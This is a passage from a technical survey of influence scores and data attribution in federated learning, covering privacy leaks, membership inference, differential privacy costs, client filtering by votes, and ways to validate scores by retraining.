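Here d* is the number of dimensions in which the clients' updates vary, and C is a constant that depends on how far the updates are from a normal distribution. Zhang and colleagues summarise the bound as O(d*/N), which suggests that the leak shrinks as the group grows.

At the default settings, however, aN is only 0.44, and the first term alone allows 0.85 bits for each of the d* dimensions, which adds up to a lot when the vector has many dimensions. With 50 clients and N = 16, it allows 0.28 bits per dimension. Increasing the group size helps only until a group contains about half the clients. The protocol excludes N = K − 1, where the groups with and without i contain the same other clients and the estimate is exact.

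The bound also assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution and that the entries of an update are independent after rescaling. A hospital with unusual patients violates the first assumption, and its update would also stand out most.

A larger gap in the analysis is that the bound covers only one estimate in one round, while the server sees all the sums used to compute that estimate. Suppose four clients have the updates 5, 3, 4 and 8, and the server estimates the first update from groups with N = 2.

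| Draw | Group with client 1 | Group without client 1 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clients 1, 2 and 3: 12 | Clients 2 and 4: 11 | 1 |
| 2 | Clients 1, 3 and 4: 17 | Clients 2 and 3: 7 | 10 |

The average estimate is 5.5, roughly the true value of 5. But the server can get exactly 5 by subtracting 7 from 12, because those two groups differ only in client 1. It can work out all four updates from the four sums.

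In the main experiment, the server received 100 sums per round, all built from the same ten updates. With almost any choice of groups, an honest-but-curious server could use linear algebra to recover every client's update exactly, without breaking the protocol. FedAttr therefore uses secure aggregation but loses its main protection, which is hiding individual updates from the server. The published analysis concerns the publisher, who receives only the estimates. But the publisher gets ten estimates of ten updates each round, and could usually solve for the updates if it learned who was in each group.

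Leakage also builds up over rounds. If the upper bound holds in each round, the bounds add up to over four bits per dimension after five rounds. Detection depends on the same buildup, because a client's constant traits become clearer as the noise averages out. The extra rounds that restored accuracy on uneven data would also double the upper bound on leakage.

### Attributing generated text to clients

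*ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces a language model's answers to the clients that trained it. Under federated averaging, the output of a linear layer in the shared model is the weighted average of the outputs that the clients' versions of the layer would produce from the same input. For every generated token, ProToken computes each client's output and takes its dot product with the gradient of the token's score with respect to the layer's output, so only the parts of the output that affect the score contribute. It adds these products over several late layers and all the tokens in the answer, and the client with the highest total is the likely source.

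Gill and colleagues describe the algorithm as respecting the privacy constraints of federated learning because it never reads raw data. However, it takes every client's individual model as input, so it cannot run behind secure aggregation. The server could instead send the layers' inputs and gradients to the clients, and each client could return its own dot product. This would hide the clients' models but reveal information about the user's prompt to every client.

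ProToken's average accuracy was 98.62% across four small language models and four subject areas. Two of six clients trained on a trigger phrase paired with a fixed refusal, so the right answer was known in advance. An attribution counted as correct if it named either of them, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. With 55 clients, 25 of which had the trigger, accuracy was 92% on one model and 95% on another. These are easy cases because only clients with the trigger taught the model the refusal. The tests do not show whether ProToken can distinguish between clients that taught the model similar facts, which is the usual situation in a federation of hospitals.

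### Influence between two parties

In multi-party computation, several parties compute a result from their combined data without showing one another their inputs or any intermediate values. *Data Appraisal Without Data Sharing* (Xu, van der Maaten and Hannun, 2022) uses it to estimate what a dataset is worth before anyone buys it. One party owns a model, its training data and a test set, and the other owns the records for sale.

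1. The model owner computes the Hessian on its own training data and solves for s, the inverse Hessian times the test gradient. This needs no encryption.
2. The model owner encrypts s and the model's parameters, and the data owner encrypts its records.
3. The parties jointly compute the records' average gradient and its dot product with s.
4. They reveal the score to both sides, or only whether it passes a threshold.

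The encrypted part takes about as much work as one training step on the new records. The protocol assumes that both parties are honest-but-curious.

For logistic regression on handwritten digits, Xu and colleagues computed influence scores for ten candidate datasets with different amounts of mislabelling. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the datasets' actual usefulness. Fine-tuning the model under encryption for four times as long gave a correlation of 1.0 with the best of three learning rates, but below 0.6 with the other two. Choosing a good learning rate is hard because the parties cannot see the training loss under encryption, and the influence score does not require one.

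Results varied more on other data. On breast cancer records, the rank correlation averaged 0.88, and it fell to 0.81 when a third of the features were missing. In a test with pictures of planes and cars, the model's training set had ten planes for every car. The correlation was 0.92 across all candidate datasets, but only 0.25 among those in which at least 55% of the pictures were cars. The score was useful for detecting that the model needed more cars, but not for judging how many would be too many.

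### When no party holds the curvature

The protocol needs so little encrypted work because the model owner holds all the data behind the Hessian, which no party does in a federation. To keep both the Hessian and the solution s secret, the clients would have to run every solver step under encryption. With 265 steps, they would make 265 encrypted passes over all the training records, compared with the protocol's single pass over the new records.

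Distributed conjugate gradient with secure aggregation takes much less computation, because each client computes its own matrix-vector product without encryption, but it reveals the query gradient to every client. As a compromise, the server can collect pooled K-FAC factors through secure aggregation and solve for s by itself, which puts it in nearly the same position as the model owner above. Clients already have the model, so they can compute their own gradients, and only the dot product with s needs encryption. However, K-FAC introduces approximation error, which can be large on non-IID data.

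In *Privately computing influence in regression models*, Richardson, Rokvic and colleagues have clients share their Hessians instead. Their protocol for linear and logistic regression involves a centre with the model, a client with new records and a second client with test data. The centre sends the inverse Hessian to the first client, which computes how its records would change the parameters. The centre forwards this change to the second client, which returns the influence score. When the first client's data are added to the model, that client also sends its Hessian to the centre, which averages it into the pooled Hessian.

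Richardson and colleagues call this multi-party computation, but none of the messages are encrypted. They argue that a large enough batch of records has no unique solution, because with d features, a client reveals d(d + 2) numbers about n records that contain n(d + 1) unknown values. By this count, 11 records would be enough with ten features.

This guarantee is weak because, as the previous section showed, background knowledge can identify the right records when the equations alone cannot. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge this. The condition also rules out scoring one record at a time, because the centre knows the Hessian and can multiply the reported parameter change by it to get an exact multiple of that record's input.

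The work is more useful for turning scores into payments. At the minimum of the training loss, the gradients sum to zero, so ordinary influence scores average zero over the training data. Payments proportional to these scores would charge some clients as much in total as they paid others. Adding second-order terms fixes this. On a red wine dataset, the average true effect of a record was 2.619 × 10⁻⁶, and the corrected estimate matched it to four digits.

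The summed scores of a new batch overstate its joint effect because its records are partly redundant, and Richardson and colleagues also calculate by how much. For linear regression with 500 existing records, the scores of 100 new ones add up to 1.31 times the actual improvement in loss, and those of 300 new ones to 1.97 times. A centre can divide the scores by this factor before paying. For deletions, the group error usually goes the other way, and the sum is too small.

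### Splitting the server in two

The privacy weakness in FedAttr, Fed-Influence and FedIF is what the server can see. Replacing the single server with two that do not collude avoids this problem. A client splits each number into two random-looking shares, for example 5 into 71 and 34 modulo 100, and sends one to each server. Neither share alone reveals anything about the number, but the servers can compute on the shares together.

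*Privacy-Preserving Federated Unlearning with Certified Client Removal* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to remove a client from a trained model. Its system, Starfish, stores every client's past gradients as shares. When a client leaves, the servers select the rounds in which its gradient was closest in direction to the change in the shared model. They replay those rounds without the client, using an approximate Hessian to estimate how the other clients' gradients would have differed. The remaining clients occasionally compute exact gradients to correct the accumulated error.

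Privacy depends on both servers following the protocol. It also depends on them not comparing shares, so different organisations would have to run them. The claim of certified removal is narrower than the title suggests, because the proof assumes a strongly convex loss and its bound contains a term in 1/(μ − 2), which makes it meaningful only if the lowest curvature μ is above 2. The experiments used neural networks, and backdoor and membership attacks showed that removal left slightly more of the client's influence than retraining did.

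The costs are high even for a small network trained on handwritten digits by 20 clients.

| Connection between the servers | Preparation | Removal | Traffic in preparation | Traffic during removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local network | 5.2 hours | 1.0 hour | 3,531 GB | 66 GB |
| Wide-area network | 7.2 hours | 1.0 hour | 3,563 GB | 67 GB |

In Starfish's preparation phase, the servers generate random numbers that the encrypted operations will use up. Starfish spares the clients most of the work, but its servers exchange far more data than retraining would. Retraining a million-parameter model for 40 rounds with the 19 remaining clients would move about 6 GB.

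Selecting the rounds is a small part of this total. The faster of two methods took 13 seconds and 0.34 GB, after preparation that took 87 seconds and 18 GB. This step computes almost the same quantity as FedIF, but uses the change in the shared model instead of the validation gradient. Two servers could therefore probably compute FedIF's scores for a small model without either seeing a client's update.

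## What influence scores reveal, and the cost of differential privacy

Encryption can hide every message in an influence calculation, but somebody eventually sees the scores, and these can reveal whose data was in the training set. Differential privacy limits this leak by adding noise, but the noise it requires is often larger than the scores.

### Explanations that show training records

Some systems explain a prediction by showing the user the training records that influenced it most. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested how many records such explanations reveal. They trained logistic regression models on hospital patient data, census records, and pictures of dogs and fish, with about 2,000 records per model. They computed each record's influence exactly, by retraining without it.

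The test assumes that an attacker already has someone's record and asks for an explanation of the model's prediction for it. If the explanation includes that record, the attacker knows for certain that it was in the training set. The table shows the share of training records that appeared in their own explanations.

| Dataset | Top 1 shown | Top 5 shown | Top 10 shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and fish images | 16% | 24% | 28% |
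| Hospital patients | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| Census records | 10% | 21% | 28% |

With the usual five records per explanation, the test exposed about a quarter of the images and census records and nearly two thirds of the patients. As the datasets grew, the share of records exposed fell slowly, but the number rose.

Unusual records were often at greater risk. Birds made up 0.6% of the image dataset, and the top five exposed 84% of them. In the hospital data, the top five exposed every child under ten. In the census data, however, only 1% of people under 20 appeared in their own explanations. Almost no one under 20 had a high income, so the model could learn that pattern without relying on any one person's record.

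An attacker who starts with no records can also try to recover the training set, but a few unusual records appear in most explanations. In the first worked example, the influence formula gives C the largest score in absolute value for queries about A, B and C, so an explanation with one record would always show C. Shokri and colleagues avoided this problem by searching for queries on which the records already found have no influence. They recovered 1,790 of 1,800 images, but only 4% to 5% of the hospital and census records, because the method finds at most about one record per input feature.

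A federation would have little reason to show one client's records to another. It is more likely to release scores, from which an attacker can only infer membership statistically.

### Inferring membership from a score

A record's score depends on all the other records, through both the trained parameters and the Hessian. In the worked example, A's score is 1.0. If B had not taken part, the parameter would be 2.2, the curvature 2.5 and A's score 0.70. If the holder of A knew the rest of the data, they could therefore tell from A's score whether B took part.

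Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Threshold KNN-Shapley*, used this dependence to design an attack. They assumed a trusted server that tells each data owner the value of their own record, as a market for medical records might do to set payments. The values were Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts a label from the most similar training records. The attacker used changes in these values to infer whether a target record was in the training data.

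Wang and colleagues measured success by the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. The best result was 0.765, but 64 of the 72 combinations of dataset and neighbourhood size gave 0.65 or less. The attack shows that the values leak information about membership, though weakly in most tests. They do not claim it is the best possible attack, and they warn that several owners could pool their values to learn more.

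How much harm membership inference does depends on the dataset. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) accepts that membership in a mental-health study is sensitive in itself. But it argues that an attack needs very high precision to be a real threat, and that the attacker can be sure of the person's identity only if the dataset covers the whole population, in which case membership is already known. By this standard, an attack that scores 0.6 is a minor threat, but an explanation that displays a patient's full record is a serious one.

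Influence scores can also help an attacker choose which records to target. *WaKA* (2024) found that, in nearest-neighbour models, records with very high or very low scores tended to be more vulnerable to membership attacks. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) uses influence estimates to predict which records are vulnerable, which would help a client decide what to protect. A record's influence on its own loss can directly reveal whether it was in the training data, but *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, notes that computing this influence requires privileged access to the model and its training information.

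The evidence is more reassuring for whole clients. In *Can Contributing More Put You at a Higher Leakage Risk?* (2025), El Mestari, Zuziak and colleagues compared clients' Shapley values with the success of membership attacks against them during training. They used four image datasets, each split among clients in three ways, and concluded that contribution scores do not substantially increase the risk. However, they accepted that a relationship existed only if at least 95% of their statistical tests were significant, so a relationship that held for only some clients would not have counted.

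### How much noise one score needs

Fu and colleagues call the conflict between differential privacy and influence scores a potentially structural contradiction, because a score is useful when it captures the effect of a single record, and differential privacy has to suppress that effect.

The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity Δ, the largest change in the output that replacing one record could cause in any dataset. A common method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation

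Δ √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

which is about 4.8Δ at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

An ordinary influence score has unlimited sensitivity, since gradients can be arbitrarily large and the inverse Hessian can magnify them. Suppose clients and the server clip every gradient to a length of at most 1 and use damping λ = 0.01. If the Hessian has no negative curvature, (H + λI)⁻¹g can still have length 1/λ = 100 when g lies along a completely flat direction. Scores can therefore range from −100 to 100, and replacing a record could change its score by 200. The noise would need a standard deviation of about 970, while two gradients along a direction with curvature 1 give a score of at most 0.99.

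More damping lowers the limit but can also make the scores less useful. The limit also fails when the loss curves downwards. Fu and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits and found that most of its curvatures lay between −0.01 and 0.01. If λ = 0.01 and the curvature is −0.0099, their sum is 0.0001, and dividing by it multiplies the gradient by 10,000.

Clipping the solution vector as well as the gradients guarantees a limit on the size of a score, but scores are so uneven that no clipping threshold suits all of them. In the same network, most scores were close to zero and a few were larger by orders of magnitude. Lowering the threshold reduces the noise required, which would otherwise hide the smaller scores, but it makes the most influential records indistinguishable from one another. Even with aggressive clipping, the estimated sensitivity stayed above the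 average size of a score.

Shapley values have a similar problem. Fu and colleagues changed a single label in a small dataset of digits and estimated the values with a common method. The largest change in any record's value was 4.6 times the average value, so the true sensitivity is at least that high.

### Other people's records in the Hessian

Adding noise to each record's gradient is not enough, because the Hessian also contains private information. Suppose only one of 100 records has any curvature along one direction, and that curvature is 1. It contributes 0.01 to the average, so with λ = 0.01 the damped inverse is 50 along that direction. Removing the record raises it to 100, which doubles that direction's contribution to every other record's score.

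The required noise depends on who sees the scores. Fu and colleagues distinguish publishing scores for the whole training set from telling each owner only their own record's score. An owner already knows their own record, so in the second case the noise only has to protect everyone else's data.

That can reduce the noise considerably in a large dataset. Assume that private training already protects the parameters, and that the empirical Fisher matrix, built from n clipped gradients, replaces the Hessian. Replacing one other record then changes an owner's score by at most

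1 / (nλ²).

With λ = 0.01 and 10,000 records, this limit is 1, which requires noise of about 4.8. With a million records, the noise falls to about 0.05. A federation of a few hospitals would probably still lose most of the information in its scores, but a federation of many phones might not. The calculation covers one score per release, and owners who compare their scores would learn more.

The server could also compute curvature from public data, which would remove this leak. Fu and colleagues do not resolve whether curvature computed this way is accurate enough, especially for unusual records.

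Scores can also leak the query. Each score is one linear equation in s, the solution for the query. A client can work out s if it learns the scores of as many records as the model has parameters and those records' gradients are linearly independent. If the query is a hospital's private test case, both it and the training records need protection.

### Scores from privately trained models

TracIn does not use the Hessian, so it can rely on the protection that private training provides. Each step of differentially private training clips every record's gradient and adds noise before updating the model. The privacy guarantee then covers all the intermediate models and anything computed from them without going back to the private data. If the query is public, an owner can use these models to compute their own record's TracIn score without any further loss of privacy for anyone else.

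In federated learning, clients receive the shared model in every round they take part in, so they can use those models to score their own records without sending anything. A differential privacy guarantee on the models would not cover published scores, though, because each score also depends on the client's private record.

Fu and colleagues measured how much private training changes the rankings. They trained a network of about 600,000 parameters on CIFAR-10 at three levels of noise, plus a comparison model with clipping but no noise. For each test image, they counted how many of the 100 highest-scoring training images were the same with and without noise.

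| Privacy level | TracIn | Second-order Shapley value for the training run |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 68 | 52% | 39% |
| ε = 7 | 46% | 41% |
| ε = 4 | 47% | 41% |

About half or more of the images dropped out of the top 100 even at ε = 68, which gives almost no formal privacy protection. Chance alone would give an overlap of about 0.2%, so the rankings keep much of their information. But the overlap hardly changes with ε, so the amount of noise may not be the main reason the rankings change. Scores also vary between ordinary training runs, and comparing two noise-free runs would show how much of the change in the rankings comes from that variation.

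Private training degraded the scores less on coarser tasks. For example, when the researchers mislabelled 10% of the training images, it only slightly reduced how well the scores could be used to find those images. The methods tested avoid the training Hessian, so these results do not show how well a private version of the influence formula would rank records.

Another option is to choose a measure of value with low sensitivity. Wang and colleagues use a classifier that considers every training record within a fixed distance of the test example, instead of a fixed number of neighbours. The resulting Shapley values depend on only three counts, and adding or removing one record changes each count by at most one, so the noise can be small. Clients could add up their counts through secure aggregation. However, these values measure a record's contribution to the nearest-neighbour classifier, not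 to the network that the federation trained.

### Repeated rounds

Each new answer about the same data uses more of the privacy budget. In the simplest accounting, the ε values add up, so 265 answers at ε = 0.1 total 26.5. More careful accounting lowers the total to about 10.6 if a small δ is allowed, but this is still a weak guarantee.

Distributed conjugate gradient could require 265 replies for a single query. To give all of them together the same protection as one reply, clients would have to add about 16 times as much Gaussian noise to each (the square root of 265). The solver would then be using noisy matrix-vector products, although it relies on each reply being consistent with the earlier ones.

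The same problem arises when a server scores a whole dataset. Computing a million scores separately may be practical, but Fu and colleagues point out that releasing them as separate private answers would quickly exhaust the privacy budget. Releasing scores once, for groups of records or whole clients, uses far less of it.

### Keeping only the sign

Rokvic and colleagues reduce the noise problem by releasing much less information. In the voting scheme described earlier, which they call lazy influence, a contributor shares a briefly trained last layer with Gaussian noise added, and the other clients test it. A tester's true vote is +1 if the layer lowers the tester's total test loss and −1 if not. The tester reports this vote with probability 1 − p, and otherwise reports +1 or −1 with equal probability.

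The server adds up the votes for each contributor and sorts the totals into two clusters. It rejects every contributor whose total is below the midpoint between the cluster centres.

Rokvic and colleagues calculate the voters' protection as

ε = 2 ln((1 − p/2) / (p/2)).

At ε = 1, p ≈ 0.755, so the server receives the true vote with probability 1 − p/2, or about 62%, and the opposite vote with probability of about 38%.

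The formula is stricter than necessary for a single yes-or-no vote. Changing the true vote changes the probability of either reply by a factor of 0.62/0.38, or about 1.65, which corresponds to ε = 0.5 by the definition given earlier. At a true ε of 1, testers could send their real vote 73% of the time.

A single randomised vote reveals little, but the noise partly cancels when the server adds up many votes. On average, each true vote contributes 1 − p, or 0.245, to the total.

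| Testers | True votes | Expected total | Typical noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | All in favour | 24.2 | 9.6 |
| 99 | 70% in favour | 9.7 | 9.6 |
| 499 | 70% in favour | 48.9 | 21.7 |

With 99 testers and a threshold of zero, the server would misjudge a unanimous vote less than 1% of the time. If the vote split 70–30, the server would be wrong about 16% of the time with 99 testers and about 1% with 499. The method therefore works best when testers agree, which is less likely on non-IID data.

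### How well the votes find bad data

Rokvic and colleagues tested lazy influence in a single round with 100 clients. Each client had 100 training images and 50 test images, and the server had first trained the model on about 1% of the dataset. The researchers corrupted 30 of the clients by replacing 90% of their training labels with random ones. The table shows the results at ε = 1. Recall is the share of corrupted clients that the server rejected, and precision is the share of rejected clients that were corrupted. The last column follows from recall and precision.

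| Dataset | Recall | Precision | Honest clients rejected, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 97% | 92% | About 3 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 94% | 69% | About 13 |
| CIFAR-100, IID | 99% | 98% | About 1 |
| CIFAR-100, non-IID | 93% | 55% | About 22 |

The server found most of the corrupted clients in every case, but on non-IID CIFAR-100 it also rejected nearly a third of the honest ones. Rokvic and colleagues argue that including a mislabelled batch does more harm than leaving out a good one. That may be true for overall accuracy, but a rejected client could be the only hospital with examples of a rare disease. More testers improve precision, which rose to 85% on non-IID CIFAR-10 with 500 clients.

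The results also depend on the clients' training settings. The researchers combined recall and precision into an F1 score, which is 1 for perfect filtering. On IID CIFAR-10, nine passes over the data gave an F1 score of 0.95 with a learning rate of 0.001, but 0.40 with a learning rate of 0.00001, which is lower than the 0.46 that rejecting every client would have given. Choosing these settings would be harder in a real federation, where nobody knows which clients have bad data.

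Real faults may also be milder than 90% random labels. The server always divides the totals into two clusters, so it will reject some clients even when all of them have good data.

### What ε covers

In the experiments, ε = 1 describes two separate guarantees. The Gaussian noise protects the contributor's training batch when the contributor shares its layer, and the randomised votes protect the testers' examples. Neither guarantee covers the ordinary updates that accepted clients send afterwards to train the model.

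The formula for votes also covers only one vote, but each tester votes on 99 contributors using the same 50 test images. If each vote has fresh noise, the simplest accounting adds the ε values of all 99 votes, which gives a total of 49.5 even at the lower figure of 0.5 per vote.

Rokvic and colleagues instead have testers store their randomised answers and reuse them. If a tester stores one answer for "helps" and another for "harms", the two answers differ about 53% of the time. In those cases, the tester's votes divide the contributors into exactly the groups that its private data produced. The server cannot tell from these votes alone which group the tester favoured, but it could probably find out by comparing them with other testers' votes. Having each tester vote on only a few contributors would improve privacy, but the server would have fewer votes to average.

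### Using lazy influence to group clients

*Lazy But Effective*, a 2025 follow-up, uses the same idea to decide which clients should train together. Each client trains the shared model briefly and sends the result to the others, which measure how much it lowers the loss on their own validation data. This time they keep the size of the change as well as its sign. Clients that help one another then train a separate model as a group.

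The method worked very well when clients fell into clear groups. In one test on CIFAR-100, the researchers divided the clients into five groups that shared no classes. The method reached 68.1% accuracy, almost the same as with perfect grouping, compared with 51.2% for the best rival method and 48.2% for ordinary federated averaging. When half the clients also had some classes from outside their group, its accuracy fell to 57.1% and varied widely between runs, but was still 17 percentage points above the best rival.

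This version gives up the privacy protections of the original. The paper doesn't describe adding noise to the models or the scores. If the server does the grouping, it sees a score for every pair of clients and can tell which clients have similar data. In a test with Norwegian, Swedish and Danish text, the groups roughly matched the three languages, so a client's group revealed its users' likely language. Communication also increases if clients share whole models. With 100 clients and a network of 12 million parameters, each client would upload about 4.8 GB to send its model directly to all the others.

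### Changing the privacy level after training

Influence functions can also estimate how a model would change if a client had used more noise. *Achieving Flexible Local Differential Privacy in Federated Learning via Influence Functions* (Carey and Wu, 2025) considers clients that randomise their records before training. If new regulations require a lower ε, a client would normally have to randomise its data again and the whole federation would have to retrain. With the paper's method, FLDP-FL, the client sends a single correction instead.

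For an attribute with d possible values, the client originally kept the true value with probability

e^ε / (d − 1 + e^ε),

and otherwise picked one of the other values at random. For a yes-or-no attribute, lowering ε from 3 to 1 reduces this probability from 95% to 73%. To estimate the new model, the client calculates each record's expected gradient under the new probabilities and subtracts the gradient of the version used in training. The new parameters are

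θ̂ − (1/N) H⁻¹ Σ (expected new gradient − old gradient),

where the sum runs over the client's records and N is the total number of records in the federation.

In the first worked example, suppose B's label of 1 is a yes-or-no answer that the first randomisation left unchanged. At ε = 1, the expected label is 0.731, so B's gradient rises from 1 to 1.269. With H = 2 and N = 3, the parameter falls by 0.045. Retraining with a label of 0.731 gives the same change, because changing a label in linear regression does not affect the curvature.

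In Carey and Wu's method, the client calculates the whole correction itself, and they count only that client's records when estimating the computation required. This suggests H is the client's own Hessian, which can differ greatly from the pooled one. In the example, B's own curvature is 1, so using it would double the correction.

Carey and Wu tested FLDP-FL with five clients and a single-layer model. When one client lowered its ε, the estimated model's accuracy was within about five percentage points of the retrained model's on all three datasets. They do not report how far the original model was from the retrained one, so it is unclear how much the correction helps. When three clients changed ε on a dataset of about 400 records, the estimated model's accuracy was 17.5 points below the retrained model's. They recommend retraining if many clients change ε or if one client with most of the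 data does.

| Dataset | Retraining, adjusted for clients working in parallel | FLDP-FL | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 285 s | 8.2 s | 35 times |
| Brain tumours (Glioma) | 9.9 s | 0.9 s | 11 times |
| Public health coverage | 144 s | 87 s | 1.6 times |

The correction also creates a privacy problem, because the client calculates the expected gradients from its original records and adds no noise. If B's true label were 0 and the first randomisation had changed it to 1, the parameter would move by −0.122 instead of −0.045. A server that knows the rest of the record could work out the true label from the correction, although the original randomisation at ε = 3 left some doubt. A client with many records reveals only a sum, but that sum is an exact function of its true data, so the new ε does not apply to the sum.

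The client could avoid this by randomising its records again at ε = 1 and calculating the correction from the new version, but the server would still have the original model. Against anyone who learned from both versions, the client's combined guarantee would be only ε = 3 + 1 = 4, weaker than the one it started with.

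## Checking whether the scores are right

An influence score is an estimate with no indication of its error, so anyone who has to pay or exclude a client because of a score needs other evidence. The natural check is leave-one-out retraining, which at client level means training again without any of one client's data, but few federations could do this.

### What retraining would take

Retraining without one client requires all the others to train again from the start. With 100 clients, that means training 100 models with one client missing, plus one with every client for comparison. Using three random seeds for each makes 303 training runs, or 151,500 rounds at 500 rounds per run. If a round takes a minute, the check takes 105 days. If the model has a million parameters and every client takes part in every round, each client transfers about 1.2 TB in total.

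The clients must also still have the same data. If each has a 1% chance of having left or deleted records since training, the chance that the other 99 can all return with the same data is 37%. Researchers avoid this problem by simulating every client themselves, as Xue and colleagues did to obtain the correlations of 0.62 to 0.99 for Fed-Influence. For central training, they can also share the retrained models. The software library *dattri* (2024) supplies 5,000 of them for each of two small digit classifiers.

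Retraining is easy in one special case, when the clients share a frozen pretrained model and fit only its last layer by ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights). The solution depends on the records only through sums, so the server can subtract one client's part and solve again without new training. *Exact Federated Continual Unlearning for Ridge Heads on Frozen Foundation Models* (2026) reports that, with 100 clients, the federated solution matched central retraining up to rounding error on four benchmarks. But the server needs each client's sums, which secure aggregation would hide.

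### Why one run is not enough

Suppose that removing a client raises the test loss by 0.01 on average, while the loss varies between runs on identical data with a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference between one run with the client and one without it then has a standard deviation of 0.028 and the wrong sign 36% of the time. Three seeds with and three without the client can show that the noise is large, but averaging them only reduces the error rate to 27%. Reducing the standard deviation of the difference to half the size of the effect takes 32 seeds with and 32 without the client, or more than 3,200 runs for 100 clients.

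Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured this noise for single records in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*. They trained small image classifiers with and without each record, using ten runs and five checkpoints per run, and tested whether the average effect differed from zero. On 500 images from CIFAR-10, the average p-value was 0.69 when the initial parameters varied and 0.49 when only batch order did, so a typical record's effect was indistinguishable from noise. They recommend relying on attribution only for the rare pairs of training and test examples where the effect clearly exceeds the noise. A client's effect is larger than a record's, but the effect of one client among 100 similar ones could still be smaller than the noise.

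The estimates also vary between runs. In *f-INE* (2025), the same record received a high influence score when it appeared early in training and a much lower one when it appeared later.

Pairing the runs reduces the number of seeds needed. *LoRIF* (2026) checked 50 records using 50 seeds and 2,550 training runs. For each seed, the runs with and without a record shared their initial parameters and batches, except that the removed record left a gap in its batch. A federation would also have to fix which clients take part in each round. If paired runs had a correlation of 0.9, the example above would need four seeds instead of 32. But neural networks can magnify small early differences, so the real correlation may be much lower.

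### Rank correlation and the linear datamodeling score

Rank correlation measures whether the estimates put clients in the right order. Without ties, Spearman's version is

1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of clients and d is the difference between a client's estimated and true rank. If the estimates for five clients swap first with second and fourth with fifth, Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 0.8. This sounds good, but a random ordering of five clients does at least as well about 7% of the time.

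Scores that rank clients perfectly can still lead to large payment errors. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) compares shares of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.97 with shares of 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35. Both sets give the same ranking, but if $10,000 is divided among the clients, the lowest-ranked client receives $100 under the first set and $3,200 under the second. Checking payments therefore requires measuring the size of the errors as well as the rank correlation.

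The linear datamodeling score, introduced earlier for records, also works for clients. It takes random subsets of half the clients and compares the sum of each subset's client scores with the loss of a model retrained on that subset. Averaging the loss over several random seeds per subset reduces the noise.

Leaving out 50 clients usually has a larger effect than leaving out one, so the noise matters less. The same retrained models can also test any number of queries and estimators. But a method can score well overall and still be badly wrong about one client. The score also requires many retrained models, usually hundreds or even thousands according to *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025).

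Using too few seeds makes every method look worse than it is. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) measures λ, the ratio of the variance between seeds to the variance between subsets. With R seeds, noise divides the ordinary (Pearson) correlation by √(1 + λ/R). The table applies this formula to the paper's measured ratios and shows the highest correlation a perfect estimator could reach.

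| Task | λ | 1 seed | 3 seeds | 5 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| WikiText-2, language modelling | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| QNLI, text classification | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

A correlation of 0.6 on CIFAR-10 could therefore be poor or nearly perfect, depending on the number of seeds. Two seeds per subset are enough to correct for the noise, because the difference between them shows how much of the variance is noise. Suppose the two-seed averages have a variance of 2.7 across subsets, and the variance between seeds is 3.4. Averaging two seeds halves the noise variance to 1.7, which leaves 1.0 for the real differences between subsets. The correction then multiplies an observed correlation of 0.30 by √(2.7/1.0), giving 0.49.

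With this method, Vary and colleagues reproduced the usual five-seed score with one half to one fifth as many retrained models. A separate correction for the small number of subsets made 32 subsets as accurate as 96 on CIFAR-10. These experiments used centralized data. If both savings carried over to clients, a federation would need 64 training runs, each with half its clients, which may be feasible for a few hospitals.

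### Simulating the federation on public data

When real clients cannot retrain, the server can pool public data, split them to resemble the clients' data, and simulate the federation on its own machines. It can then repeatedly retrain without some of the simulated clients and compare the results with the scores.

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues checked influence scores against true Shapley values, using nine clients and four image datasets. They got the true values by retraining from scratch on every subset of clients, which takes 511 models for nine clients. Round-by-round Shapley values had rank correlations of 0.97 or higher with the true ones. Scores from leaving out each client's update in a single round did much worse, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.75.

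The simulation has to combine updates the same way the real federation does, because the scores depend on how updates are combined. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*. Most tests of scoring methods assume plain averaging.

Checking the scores also requires a sound reference to compare them with. Geimer and colleagues simulated over 12,000 federations, covering four datasets and nine seeds, but took each client's dataset size as its true contribution. By that standard, a client with thousands of near-duplicates should score highly. The influence of the crowdworkers described earlier did not correlate with how much they had written, which suggests that size is a poor substitute for retraining.

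Passing this test with simulated clients shows that the code works and that the estimator suits this type of model and split, but the real clients may not resemble the simulated ones. Researchers usually vary how many records or which classes each client has, while real hospitals also differ in their scanners, patients and labelling mistakes.

### Planting a client with known faults

To test the scores in the real federation, the organisers can deliberately corrupt one client's labels. If the scores are right, this client should rank last or close to it. The test should use a copy of the model so the bad labels don't damage the one in use.

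Jaramillo Velez and colleagues planted one client with flipped labels among honest ones and counted how many times in ten runs it received the lowest score. In another experiment, they randomised a different share of the labels in each of nine clients, from 0% to 100% in equal steps. This kind of test is more demanding because the scores have to put all nine clients in order.

A method that passes a planted-fault test can detect a large fault of the kind planted. Passing is weak evidence that the method can rank honest clients, whose differences are smaller, and, as DataInf's results showed, it does not prove that the scores approximate retraining. Testing with planted faults still reveals more than measuring overall accuracy, as in HF-KCU's backdoor test.

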